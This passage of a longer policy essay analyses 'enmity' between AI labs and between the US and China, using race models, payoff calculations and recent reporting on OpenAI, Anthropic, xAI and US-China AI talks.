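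He also said that Google had more or less a monopoly on AI when he helped create OpenAI. If so, one company largely determined whether and how soon AI would arrive "anyway". Persuading or regulating that company might have been easier than getting half a dozen rivals to agree.

The founders also thought they had little time. In early 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called a deep mind would probably pass 10% within two or three years. In a 2017 memo, Sutskever saw a real chance of AGI in as little as four years. These forecasts made joining the race seem more urgent than it turned out to be, although a 10% estimate was not necessarily bad just because the event didn't happen.

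A single founder can fairly reply that staying out would not have kept anyone else out. Every founder who reasons this way can say the same, but if none of the four labs existed, fewer companies would be in the race and powerful AI would probably be further off. The belief that powerful AI is inevitable therefore comes closer to being true as more founders accept it.

### Why it matters who leads

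A founder motivated only by distrust would not mind losing to a rival that a trusted inspector had certified as equally safe. By this test, Musk's objection to DeepMind's philosophy and Brockman and Sutskever's objection to Musk's control both express enmity. Amodei's worry about leaving AI in authoritarian hands is also a reason for enmity, but Anthropic's reference to developers less focused on safety expresses a belief about safety.

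Altman's testimony is harder to classify. He said the founders didn't want any one person to control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". Someone who holds this view has high enmity towards any winner with sole control, but could have low enmity towards a competitor whose power is shared. Altman's own company can satisfy this view only if its chief executive doesn't have the final say.

One objection is that it may not matter who leads, because every developer faces the same market and uses similar methods. The usual answer is that some developers take more precautions than others. How much that difference matters depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If it is easy, every developer will manage it, and the only reason to prefer one winner to another is enmity. If it is impossible, every developer will fail, and it makes no difference who wins. The safety argument for being at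 the frontier is strongest between these extremes, where a careful lab would succeed and a careless one would not.

### Whether the lab is safer than the alternative

OpenAI's founders thought they would be more responsible than Google, and Anthropic's founders later thought they would be more responsible than OpenAI. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, started xAI as an alternative to it, and Sutskever left OpenAI to build superintelligence safely. People often treat this history as a refutation of the argument, since not every lab can be the safest.

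The claims can be compatible, because each new lab could be safer than the one before it, with Anthropic safer than OpenAI and OpenAI safer than Google. But Musk and Altman contradict each other, since each says the other should not be in charge. Founders have also been bad at predicting whom they would trust. Musk helped choose Altman and Sutskever as partners, and Sutskever later spent about a year collecting evidence about Altman's conduct for OpenAI's directors. If people who worked together every day misjudged one another this badly, a founder's confidence in a new team is weak evidence that it will be careful.

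There is also a selection effect. Suppose ten groups of equally careful researchers each estimate, with random errors, how much safer they would be than the existing labs. The groups that overestimate themselves are the most likely to start companies. A sincere founder should therefore lower the estimate before acting on it, even without a specific reason to doubt it.

A competitor's praise should count for more than a lab's praise of itself. Musk now calls Amodei a principled person who really worries about AI, and eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader* quotes him as saying that everyone he met at Anthropic "cared a great deal about doing the right thing". But xAI is now part of Musk's company SpaceX, and Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing power, so he is praising a major customer as well as a rival. Musk has also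 proposed letting leading labs examine one another's models for a week or two before release. That would be a better test because it would produce evidence about the models and not just about their makers' characters.

A safety-focused lab should also be compared with the developer it would displace. It may be safer than the worst developer in the race but have little chance of taking that developer's place. If it would mostly displace another careful lab, being safer than the worst developer is not a reason for it to be at the frontier.

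### Whether entry adds more danger than it removes

A new lab might win the race and avoid a disaster that a rival would have caused, but its entry might also make its rivals hurry. Suppose that without the lab, the risk of disaster is 30%. The lab has a one in five chance of winning, and if it wins, the risk is only 10%. If its rivals do not react, its entry lowers the total risk to 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%. If they hurry so much that a win by one of them carries a 35% risk, the total is back at 30%. So even though a win by the lab carries a third of the original risk, its entry increases the total risk if it raises the risk from a rival's win by more than five percentage points.

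A lab with enmity would enter under worse conditions, because it also values winning for its own sake. At an enmity of 0.3, it would enter as long as a rival's win carried less than about a 45% risk. At that threshold, its entry would raise the total risk from 30% to 38%. The lab could be honest about every number and still do harm, because it wants to win enough to accept the added risk.

The 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests how rivals might react. With two labs, an enmity of 0.5, μ = 1 and publicly known capabilities, the risk of disaster is 42%. Adding a third identical lab raises it to 53%. But the frontier argument is about an unusually careful newcomer, a case the paper does not work out. The table shows several such cases, derived from the paper's equations. "70% as safe" means that the same level of precautions is only 70% as likely to prevent a disaster.

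| The third lab | Risk without it | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 0.5, and as safe as the others | 42% | 53% |
| Enmity of 0, as safe as the others, and trusts them | 42% | 42% |
| Enmity of 0, as safe as the others, but thinks they are 70% as safe | 42% | 49% |
| Enmity of 0, and the others are 70% as safe but don't accept this | 59% | 59% |
| Enmity of 0, and the others are 70% as safe and accept this | 59% | 53% |

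In the model, a newcomer that does not care who wins and trusts its rivals leaves the risk unchanged, for any μ and any level of enmity shared by the other two labs. When it is behind, it puts no pressure on the leader. When it is ahead, it has to cut its precautions to hold off the more hostile lab behind it, and its lead is on average no larger than that of the lab it displaced.

Distrust makes the newcomer more dangerous. If it wrongly thinks its rivals are less safe, it will cut its precautions to stop them winning, and the leader has to cut its own too. Even if the newcomer is right about them, this pressure cancels out the benefit of its better methods. The risk falls only when the rivals also accept that the newcomer is safer, because they then mind losing to it less and compete less hard. With a larger safety gap, however, the risk falls slightly even if they don't accept this, from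 71% to 69% when the rivals are half as safe as the newcomer.

Defenders can answer that a careful lab may replace a careless one instead of adding another lab to the race. If the same money and researchers would otherwise have gone to a third hostile lab, the careful one lowers the risk from 53% to 42%. This is probably the best version of the argument, but it fits the history poorly. Google carried on after OpenAI appeared, OpenAI carried on after seven of its leaders left to start Anthropic, and all three carried on after xAI was founded. Anthropic may have slowed OpenAI somewhat by taking its people, but it did not replace it.

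Another defence is that a small newcomer won't worry its rivals. Altman testified that he almost did not start OpenAI because Google was so far ahead (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). In the race model, a distant follower puts little pressure on the leader, but a lab that far behind is also too far behind to win. If it catches up, it could win, but it could also make its rivals hurry.

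OpenAI's rivals reacted from the start. On launch day, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and he proposed raising everyone's pay. A weak lab could also help the leader. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who worked for Musk at Tesla, warned him that if OpenAI could not compete but kept publishing its research, it might be making things worse, because Google could copy any advance and use it on a larger scale.

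Musk now thinks the plan backfired. In 2026 he said that creating OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's later departure from OpenAI, had sped AI up, which he had not intended. He has reasons to criticise OpenAI, but here he is also criticising his own decision. The founders assumed that their entry would remove at least as much danger as it added through speed. Musk's account casts some doubt on that, though he can't know how fast Google would have moved alone.

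### What labs say they gain at the frontier

Frontier labs also say that their position helps them do better safety research, influence industry standards and advise governments. These benefits could reduce the risk even if a rival wins. In the earlier example, if the newcomer's entry raises the risk from a rival's win to 36%, the total risk is 31%, slightly worse than staying out. If its safety research then cuts the rivals' risk by a tenth, the total falls to 28%, and entry is worthwhile again.

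Access to models is the most concrete benefit. A researcher can't study a dangerous ability before some model has it, and companies may keep their most capable models private for months. But outside researchers can study models once they are released, and the best Chinese models, several of which anyone can download, are not far behind. A frontier lab therefore mainly gains time, perhaps half a year. That could be valuable if progress is fast, but it has to be weighed against the time everyone loses because of an extra competitor. Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside AI companies would also weaken this argument if it succeeded, since safety researchers could study the newest models without owning a lab.

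There is some evidence that labs copy one another's standards. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger precautions to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within the next nine months. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence. And a written policy helps only if the company follows it even when doing so is inconvenient.

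A small safety institute would probably not have been invited to sign the White House Accord. But the accord does not limit how fast each lab moves, and a company involved in policymaking can also argue for rules that suit it. A lab's influence on policy benefits safety only if it produces rules that would not otherwise exist and that restrain the lab as well as its competitors.

### Whether the lab stays careful under pressure

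Staying at the frontier costs so much that it can change the lab. OpenAI began with donations and a promise not to seek profit. Sutskever concluded that it needed the best results each year, which meant it also needed investors. In their September 2017 email, written before they had created the for-profit company, he and Brockman admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had influenced their decisions and kept them from challenging Musk's demand for control.

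CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that by 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's AI company were all preparing to sell shares to the public. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell says investors will not tolerate anyone who has second thoughts. When a founder with low enmity raises money from investors who have no stake in competitors, the founder gives some influence to people whose enmity is probably high.

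*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified at the trial that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. Altman told the court that he considers himself honest and trustworthy. A safety board offers little protection if an executive can bypass it by misinforming a colleague, though the incident does not show that the model was unsafe.

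Labs have tried to protect themselves from investors through their legal structure. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation still controls the company, and its stake was worth $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025. Safe Superintelligence planned to avoid the problem by having no customers to please. These arrangements could help, but they do not remove the pressure of having a hostile rival close behind. Even a board that wanted only to minimise the risk of disaster would cut precautions if it believed that a rival taking even fewer precautions would otherwise win.

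A lab could answer that it will slow down if the danger becomes clear enough. How much this would help depends on what its rivals do next, since one lab's restraint achieves far less in Gan's model than a limit on all labs. A promise to be careful at the frontier is therefore more valuable if it helps bring about such a limit.

### Whether the reasoning is self-serving

Under the frontier argument, ambitious people should do what they might have wanted to do anyway, which is run an important company and build the world's most advanced technology. The judge in Musk's case called it ironic that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks he described. De Freitas objected to leaving such decisions to "a bunch of billionaires playing with scientists". Both criticisms apply equally to Altman, Amodei and Sutskever, who also warn about AI while running companies that build it.

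Defenders reply that someone has to build AI well, and that if everyone who worries about it stays away, only people who do not worry will build it. They are right that the world gains if a lab really is safer, does not speed up its rivals and takes a place that would otherwise go to a worse developer, even if its founder mainly wants to be famous. The motive still matters because nobody outside the lab can check most of these premises, so the founder's own judgement is a large part of the evidence for them.

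One sign of a self-serving argument is that its conclusion stays the same when the reasons change. Musk helped start OpenAI because he feared AI could end humanity. In 2026 he said that even if there were a button to stop AI, people probably should not press it, because the most likely outcome is abundance for all. MyJoyOnline quotes him as saying that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI" and that people can either be sad about it or "join the club". He may have changed his mind, but fear and optimism have both led him to build AI, so outsiders can infer little from that decision about how dangerous he thinks it is.

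Another test is whether founders consider helping an existing lab. Someone who only wanted the safest developer to win would often do more good by joining or funding it than by starting a competitor, which adds to the race. OpenAI's charter promises to help a rival in this way in some circumstances. Musk now praises Anthropic's leaders and sells them computing power, but his company still trains its own models to compete with theirs. A founder might do this because he believes even the best existing lab isn't safe enough or because he wants to win, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

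## Enmity between states and between ideologies

Governments, like labs, argue that they have to reach the frontier before someone worse does. Enmity between states is probably higher than between labs, because no court or regulator would protect a defeated state from the winner. Some American officials and writers consider a Chinese victory nearly as bad as a disaster, while Chinese state media describe American calls for caution as a way to hold China back.

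### Why a rival state's victory is more frightening

When a company loses to a competitor in the same country, its owners may lose their money, but its staff can move to the winner, its customers can buy the winner's product, and the government can tax, sue or break up the winner. A state that loses to a rival could find its weapons useless and its government overthrown.

The losing side might also never get a second chance. Past dictatorships depended on soldiers, police and officials who could refuse orders, and their leaders eventually died. A regime whose AI did all this work could last much longer. Rendall and colleagues think it is reasonable to fear that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, because it would be so useful for coercion and manipulation.

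Losing to a rival company is less frightening than losing to a rival state only while governments remain stronger than the companies they regulate. A company whose AI could defeat an army would not have to obey a court, which is why OpenAI's founders worried about an "AGI dictatorship" under one of their own colleagues.

### The case against letting an authoritarian state win

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument in a series of essays in June 2024. He wrote that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". *Against racing to AGI* quotes him and lists four assumptions behind such arguments:

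- AGI is possible soon.
- Whoever alone controls it could dominate everyone else.
- A country's security depends on who gains that power.
- Some other country is racing, or soon will be.

Only the assumption about security reflects enmity. Its supporters fear that an authoritarian winner would abolish free elections and control whole populations, at home and abroad.

American officials have adopted the goal of winning. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory "imperative". In November 2026 President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). SI stands for super intelligence, his administration's name for AI in general. Among industry leaders, Altman and Amodei both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI first. The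 venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote in an essay that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance".

These people all want to win, but their enmity may differ. Trump said in September 2026 that AI "will not be taking over the rest of the world" and called such worries a hoax. Someone who sees no danger in racing will race at any enmity above zero, so Trump's wish to win is weak evidence of how he would compare a Chinese victory with a real catastrophe. The Andreessen Horowitz essay is similarly ambiguous, because the greatest risk could be the most likely one rather than the worst one.

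Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has a more immediate worry about how people use AI that already exists. Frudd quotes him as saying that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American labs to stay at the frontier. Better protection against cyberattacks could reduce this worry even if the United States fell behind.

Aschenbrenner took the danger of losing control seriously and saw a lead as a way to reduce it. He wanted the United States to get far enough ahead that it could use part of its lead for extra safety work, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that China would have to refrain from attacking before the United States finished, and that Washington would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting the regime, or else disarm China and overthrow its government without unacceptable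 losses. The plan also depends on the American government wanting to use its lead for safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

That last objection seems the most damaging. Amodei's proposal that American companies slow down by no more than their lead depends on the same willingness. A lead helps safety only if the leader pauses to use it, and a government that finds any Chinese success intolerable will always want a larger lead.

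### Three dangers of a race between states

Rendall and colleagues argue that in a race the United States could lose, it could provoke a war, or people could lose control of the AI. They think a rival might not start a preventive war, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But they think a state might take the risk if it saw that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

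How much a state cares about each danger depends on its enmity. At an enmity of 1, only the chance of its own safe win matters. In an invented example, racing raises this chance from 40% to 45%, but also raises the risk of disaster from 10% to 30% and lowers the rival's chance of a safe win from 50% to 25%. At an enmity of 1, racing is worth 0.45 and holding back is worth 0.40, so the state races. At an enmity of 0.2, the state values a safe win by the rival at 0.8 of its own, so racing is worth 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.65 and holding back is worth 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.80. In this example, the state races only if its enmity is above 0.8.

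Warnings about losing control may therefore fail to persuade someone who believes them, if that person also thinks defeat would be just as bad.

### Whether the winner could dominate the loser

The case for high enmity depends on the winner gaining a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* gives several reasons to doubt that the winner would get one.

AI may improve in many small steps, none of which is enough to defeat a rival one step behind. A winner might need to be at level 30 while its rival was still at level 15. Military power also depends on large numbers of weapons, such as drones, and better software does not immediately produce them. Catching up is often easier than leading, since a follower can train its model on the leader's answers.

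The follower could also steal the leader's model. The paper cites a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3. If theft failed, a state that expected to be dominated could sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres.

A common reply is that AI could start improving itself so quickly that a small lead would become enormous. The paper answers that such rapid improvement would also make humans more likely to lose control, in which case no state would have the advantage. It presents none of these points as conclusive. AI could strengthen a company's defences against theft, for instance. The point about small steps is probably the most important, because it applies even if nobody steals or attacks anything. But a six-month lead could cover many steps if progress became fast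 enough.

A state's enmity falls if it doubts that the winner could dominate the loser, even if its opinion of its rival stays the same. Suppose a state values a disaster at 0. If the winner can dominate the loser, the state values its own safe win at 100 and its rival's at 10. If the winner cannot, it values them at 80 and 70. When the state is certain that the winner could dominate, its enmity is (100 − 10)/100, or 0.9. If it thinks the chance is one in two, its own win is worth 90 on average and its rival's 40, so its enmity is 0.56. If it thinks the chance is one in five, its enmity is 0.31.

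The paper also revises the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma between two states. At first, a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. The paper lowers the payoff for both racing to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because domination is uncertain. Racing is then better only if the rival also races, since a state gets 3 either way if the rival holds back.

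That conclusion is fragile because racing alone and joint restraint are now tied at 3, so even a slight extra benefit from winning would bring the dilemma back. The table also still treats losing to a lone racer as worse than both sides racing. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's domination, but leaves this out of the table. Including it could make restraint the better choice even against a rival that races, as it is in the pausing game when enmity is below 0.21.

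### Whether defeat is as bad as catastrophe

For most people, defeat seems less bad than catastrophe. Most would normally survive a conquest, and their descendants might one day change the regime, which would be impossible after extinction. The two outcomes are more plausibly equally bad for a country's leaders, who might lose their power, freedom and lives in either case. Since leaders make the decisions, a state may act as if its enmity were close to 1 even when most of its citizens' enmity is much lower.

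Victory may also be less valuable than advocates of racing assume. Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. Suppose a citizen values a free country's win at 100, life under any AI-backed dictatorship at 20 and disaster at 0. The citizen's enmity towards an authoritarian rival is then 0.8. If their own country's win has a one in four chance of also ending in dictatorship, it is worth only 80, and enmity falls to 0.75. If the chance is one in two, enmity is still 0.67. The risk of dictatorship at home therefore weakens the case for racing only modestly, unless that risk is high.

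In *Part III* of their series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study an agreement that AI chips would help verify or enforce. Their model treats defeat as no better than catastrophe, which they admit is probably unrealistic. They add that correcting this could make breaking an agreement more tempting, but they do not calculate by how much.

In their model, keeping the agreement preserves the balance of power, which is worth 1. Winning a race is worth *U*, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If one state secretly breaks the agreement, a race follows. Catastrophe happens with probability *d*, and otherwise the cheater wins with probability *p*. When defeat is also worth 0, cheating is unattractive if

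*U*(1 − *d*)*p* < 1

Now let defeat be worth *U*(1 − *e*), as the definition of enmity implies. The condition becomes

*U*(1 − *d*)(1 − *e*(1 − *p*)) < 1

Aarne and Petrie use *U* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1 as an example. In the table, *U* stays at 1.5 and the value of defeat varies.

| Value of defeat | Enmity | Agreement holds if the cheater's chance of winning is below (*d* = 10%) | Agreement holds if the risk of catastrophe is above (*p* = 60%) |
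|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 74% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 68% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 57% | 12% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 48% | 17% |

Lower enmity makes this agreement less stable. Nobody wins while the agreement lasts, so lower enmity only makes a race more appealing. At an enmity of 0.5, a state would rather race on equal terms than keep the agreement. In the pausing game, lower enmity helped by making a joint pause more attractive, because someone still won after the pause.

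The table assumes that a state gains just as much from victory when defeat is mild, so it does not show that hostility between states is useful. If defeat is mild because winners take little from losers, victory is worth less too. With *U* at 1.1 and a 10% risk of catastrophe, the agreement holds at any level of enmity, however likely the cheater is to win.

High enmity also makes it worse to be the second to cheat. If the first to cheat wins 74% of the time, going first instead of second is worth 0.65 at an enmity of 1 and half as much at 0.5. So although a more hostile state has less reason to cheat a partner it trusts, it has more reason to cheat first if it suspects its partner will cheat.

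### "Better dead than red"

Taken literally, the Cold War slogan "better dead than red" expresses an enmity above 1, since it means that death is better than life under communism. Campaigners for nuclear disarmament reversed it to "better red than dead", so people on the same side of the Cold War disagreed about how bad defeat would be.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang interpret the slogan less literally. They say it implied that losing to an adversary was worse than *risking* nuclear war. They fear that officials in an AI race might similarly tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

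Accepting a risk of disaster requires much less enmity than preferring certain death to defeat. Suppose holding back guaranteed a safe defeat, while racing carried a 20% risk of disaster and, if disaster was avoided, an even chance of winning. A state would then race at any enmity above 0.33. Even officials who think extinction is several times as bad as defeat could therefore be tempted to take the gamble that Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

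Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to show that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war, and suggest that a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. But the crisis does not show that American leaders thought defeat was worse than nuclear war, because they may have believed war was unlikely. The outcomes also differed from those in a race, since both sides could compromise and eventually did.

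Slogans may exaggerate enmity, too. A state that convinces its enemy it would rather die than surrender is harder to threaten, so its leaders have a reason to say this whether or not they mean it. In private they may be more careful. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Making a rival's arsenal safer is consistent with an enmity below 1, but it is weak evidence, because a Soviet accident could have killed Americans and the devices did not help the Soviet Union win.

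Some people probably have an enmity above 1 towards a rival state because they expect its victory to bring permanent tyranny. Whether a Chinese victory would do so depends on what China's government would do with its power, and much of the American argument assumes the answer.

### The Chinese account

Chinese state media describe American policy as containment. In September 2026, after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slower pace, Global Times (2026), a state newspaper, called their proposals part of a "silent AI Cold War". It argued that the executives wanted to protect America's advantage in chips and closed models, and to write the rules for AI without China. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted in the article, said demands for outside evaluators would let a few American companies turn safety into a barrier to entry.

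The article is propaganda in places. Most of its experts are anonymous, and it treats Trump's dismissal of AI safety and Amodei's call for caution as parts of one strategy. But some of its evidence is sound. Anthropic has called for tighter export controls on chips and explicitly linked them to keeping America's lead. A company can sincerely worry about safety and still want its own country to win.

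China's official statements are milder. At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules.

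A slowdown that preserves the American lead is less attractive to China than to the United States. In the pausing game, each developer had an even chance of winning after a joint pause, and would pause alongside its rival at an enmity of up to 0.30. If China expected only a one-in-five chance of winning after the pause, that limit would fall to about 0.19, assuming that it could still win by racing alone. So China might reject such a slowdown even if it were as concerned about safety as the United States and no more hostile.

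It is unclear whether China is racing to superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed almost all of the story that it is. *Against racing to AGI* noted in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, that researchers still moved between countries and that developers released many leading models openly. These are reasonable signs that China is not racing, but a secret programme would be hard to see, and restrictions have tightened since. Both papers warn that American fear could push China into a race it had not planned to join.

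### Divides within one country

People in the same country can also disagree about which developer should win. Some want developers to release their models openly, so that anyone can download and change them, while others want companies to keep control. A supporter of open models may fear that one company will hold too much power. This fear is a source of enmity because it would remain even if an inspector certified the company's AI as safe. A supporter of closed models may fear that criminals will misuse an open one. This is a worry about disaster, and convincing evidence that the model was safe would remove it, unless the supporter also wanted to protect a company's profits.

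The Chinese state newspaper Global Times praises China's progress in open models and accuses American companies of using security as an excuse to protect closed ones. An American who favours openness for domestic reasons may therefore agree with a foreign rival, while one who distrusts the large American labs may still prefer them to Chinese developers.

People who want to accelerate AI and people who want to slow it down disagree mostly about how dangerous it is. Trump calls fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Her position does not imply high enmity towards any lab, because someone who expects every lab to fail has no reason to care which one wins.

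She was responding to an essay by Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer. He wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Meta is itself building frontier models, so the disagreement over acceleration and caution is not simply between the companies and their critics.

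Party politics can make a lab's success unwelcome for reasons unrelated to AI. Global Times reports that Amodei urged people he knew to support Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, and that Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Trump has suggested that critics who warn about AI have political motives. A Republican who thinks Anthropic's success would help the Democrats has some enmity towards it, and may also dismiss its safety warnings as campaigning. Dismissing the warnings could be more harmful than the enmity, because it leads a politician to see less danger from every lab.

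### What surveys can measure

Asking survey respondents only whether a country should win the AI race does not measure enmity, and neither does asking whether AI should be safe, because people can say yes to both. Trump, for example, wants to stay ahead and, according to Frudd, also supports "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they don't destroy trillions of dollars of value.

Expert surveys, including those behind the median risk estimates mentioned earlier, have mostly measured how likely a disaster is. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such answers do not show whether respondents would mind losing to China.

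A survey could ask directly, "Suppose a rival country is certain to build very powerful AI safely. What is the largest risk of a worldwide catastrophe you would accept for your own country to build it instead?" A respondent who answered 10% would have an enmity of 0.1. The question would have to specify what the rival would do with its victory, since one person might imagine a lost market and another a military occupation. Asking it in both countries would also show whether each side overestimates the other's hostility.

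### Where the US–China dialogue stands

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That gives Washington a reason to attend, but it would also make China more guarded.

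In September, after Xi visited Washington, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. But the White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and promised the next exchange by November, while China's State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and promised the exchange in November.

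Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent expected the two sides to advance the dialogue at the Shenzhen summit. He wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up the incident channel. After the summit, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not make major military decisions without human involvement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails".

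The agreement on military AI is thin so far. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned it. According to the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (volny.centrum.cz), the Chinese account mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. The report also notes that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands, so the principle is not entirely new. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored.

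The measures the two sides have announced do not limit how fast either develops AI. Bessent told CNBC that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and the new American chip restrictions remained in place. Sharing methods for testing models could still reduce distrust, but not the fear of what a rival would do with AI that worked.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027. If the dispute over chips ends the truce, the dialogue on AI may end too.

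## What conduct and experiments reveal about the size of enmity

Nobody appears to have measured enmity between AI developers directly. That would require asking the people in charge a question like the one suggested for surveys, and getting honest answers. The available evidence is what developers do and how volunteers behave in paid games, and both reveal less than they seem to. Most of what the leading labs have done would make sense for a lab with an enmity of 0.9 or for one with an enmity of 0.1 that distrusts its rivals.

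### What a decision to race implies

On the scale where a developer's own safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0, its average payoff is

payoff = chance of no disaster − *e* × chance that a rival wins safely

Slowing down normally raises both chances. If a developer refuses to slow down, and nothing else affects its decision, then

*e* > (fall in the risk of disaster) / (rise in the rival's chance of a safe win)

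where both changes are those that slowing down would have caused. The table applies this rule to the pause-or-race game, in which a developer that races alone always wins unless there is a disaster.

| Situation of a developer that races | Slowing down would cut the risk by | It would raise the rival's chance by | Implied enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rival would pause, racing alone carries a 10% risk | 10 points | 50 points | above 0.20 |
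| Equal rival would pause, racing alone carries a 25% risk | 25 points | 50 points | above 0.50 |
| Rival races too, slowing cuts the risk from 25% to 15% | 10 points | 47.5 points | above 0.21 |
| Rival races too, slowing cuts the risk from 25% to 24% | 1 point | 38.5 points | above 0.03 |

If a developer races against an equal rival that would pause, its choice implies an enmity of more than twice the risk. If the rival is also racing, the same choice can imply almost nothing about the developer's enmity, because slowing down gives the rival the win and may barely reduce the danger.

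The inference also depends on who is ahead. Suppose that racing alone carries a 10% risk and the rival would pause. A leader that would win 80% of the time after a joint pause would race only if its enmity were above 0.5, while a follower that would win 20% of the time would race if its enmity were above 0.125.

In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, and Musk has said there is a 10% to 20% chance that it ends humanity. If all of this risk came from racing, and their rivals were ready to pause, Amodei's enmity would be above 0.5, and Musk's would be above 0.2 at the low end of his range or 0.4 at the high end. But both were talking about AI in general. If a joint pause still left a 20% risk, racing at a 25% risk would imply only that enmity was at least 0.125. Their rivals were not ready to pause either. Murgia reports in *Can AI's leaders really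 put aside rivalry for the common good?* that the labs insisted they would keep training new models even as their leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026.

Distrust makes the inference weaker still, because conduct reveals only effective enmity, which includes distrust.

A lab's enmity includes the money it would get only by winning, but not the revenue it earns during the race. If racing brings in revenue worth 5% of the gap between a safe win and a disaster, the enmity threshold for racing at a 10% risk falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

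### The rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic

The release of ChatGPT is a well-documented case of a lab hurrying because of a rival. *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, a Reuters investigation published in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI had considered a March 2023 launch for a chat assistant. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later.

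Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022, and later said it had held Claude back to do safety research. OpenAI did not wait. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was responding to a rumour that Anthropic was about to compete, so he did not expect Anthropic to hold back.

The episode shows that OpenAI reacted quickly to Anthropic, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's enmity was high. Few people thought a chatbot of that period could cause a catastrophe. If Altman believed that hurrying added a 0.1% risk of disaster, and that waiting would raise Anthropic's chance of eventually winning by 20 percentage points, he would have hurried at any enmity above 0.005.

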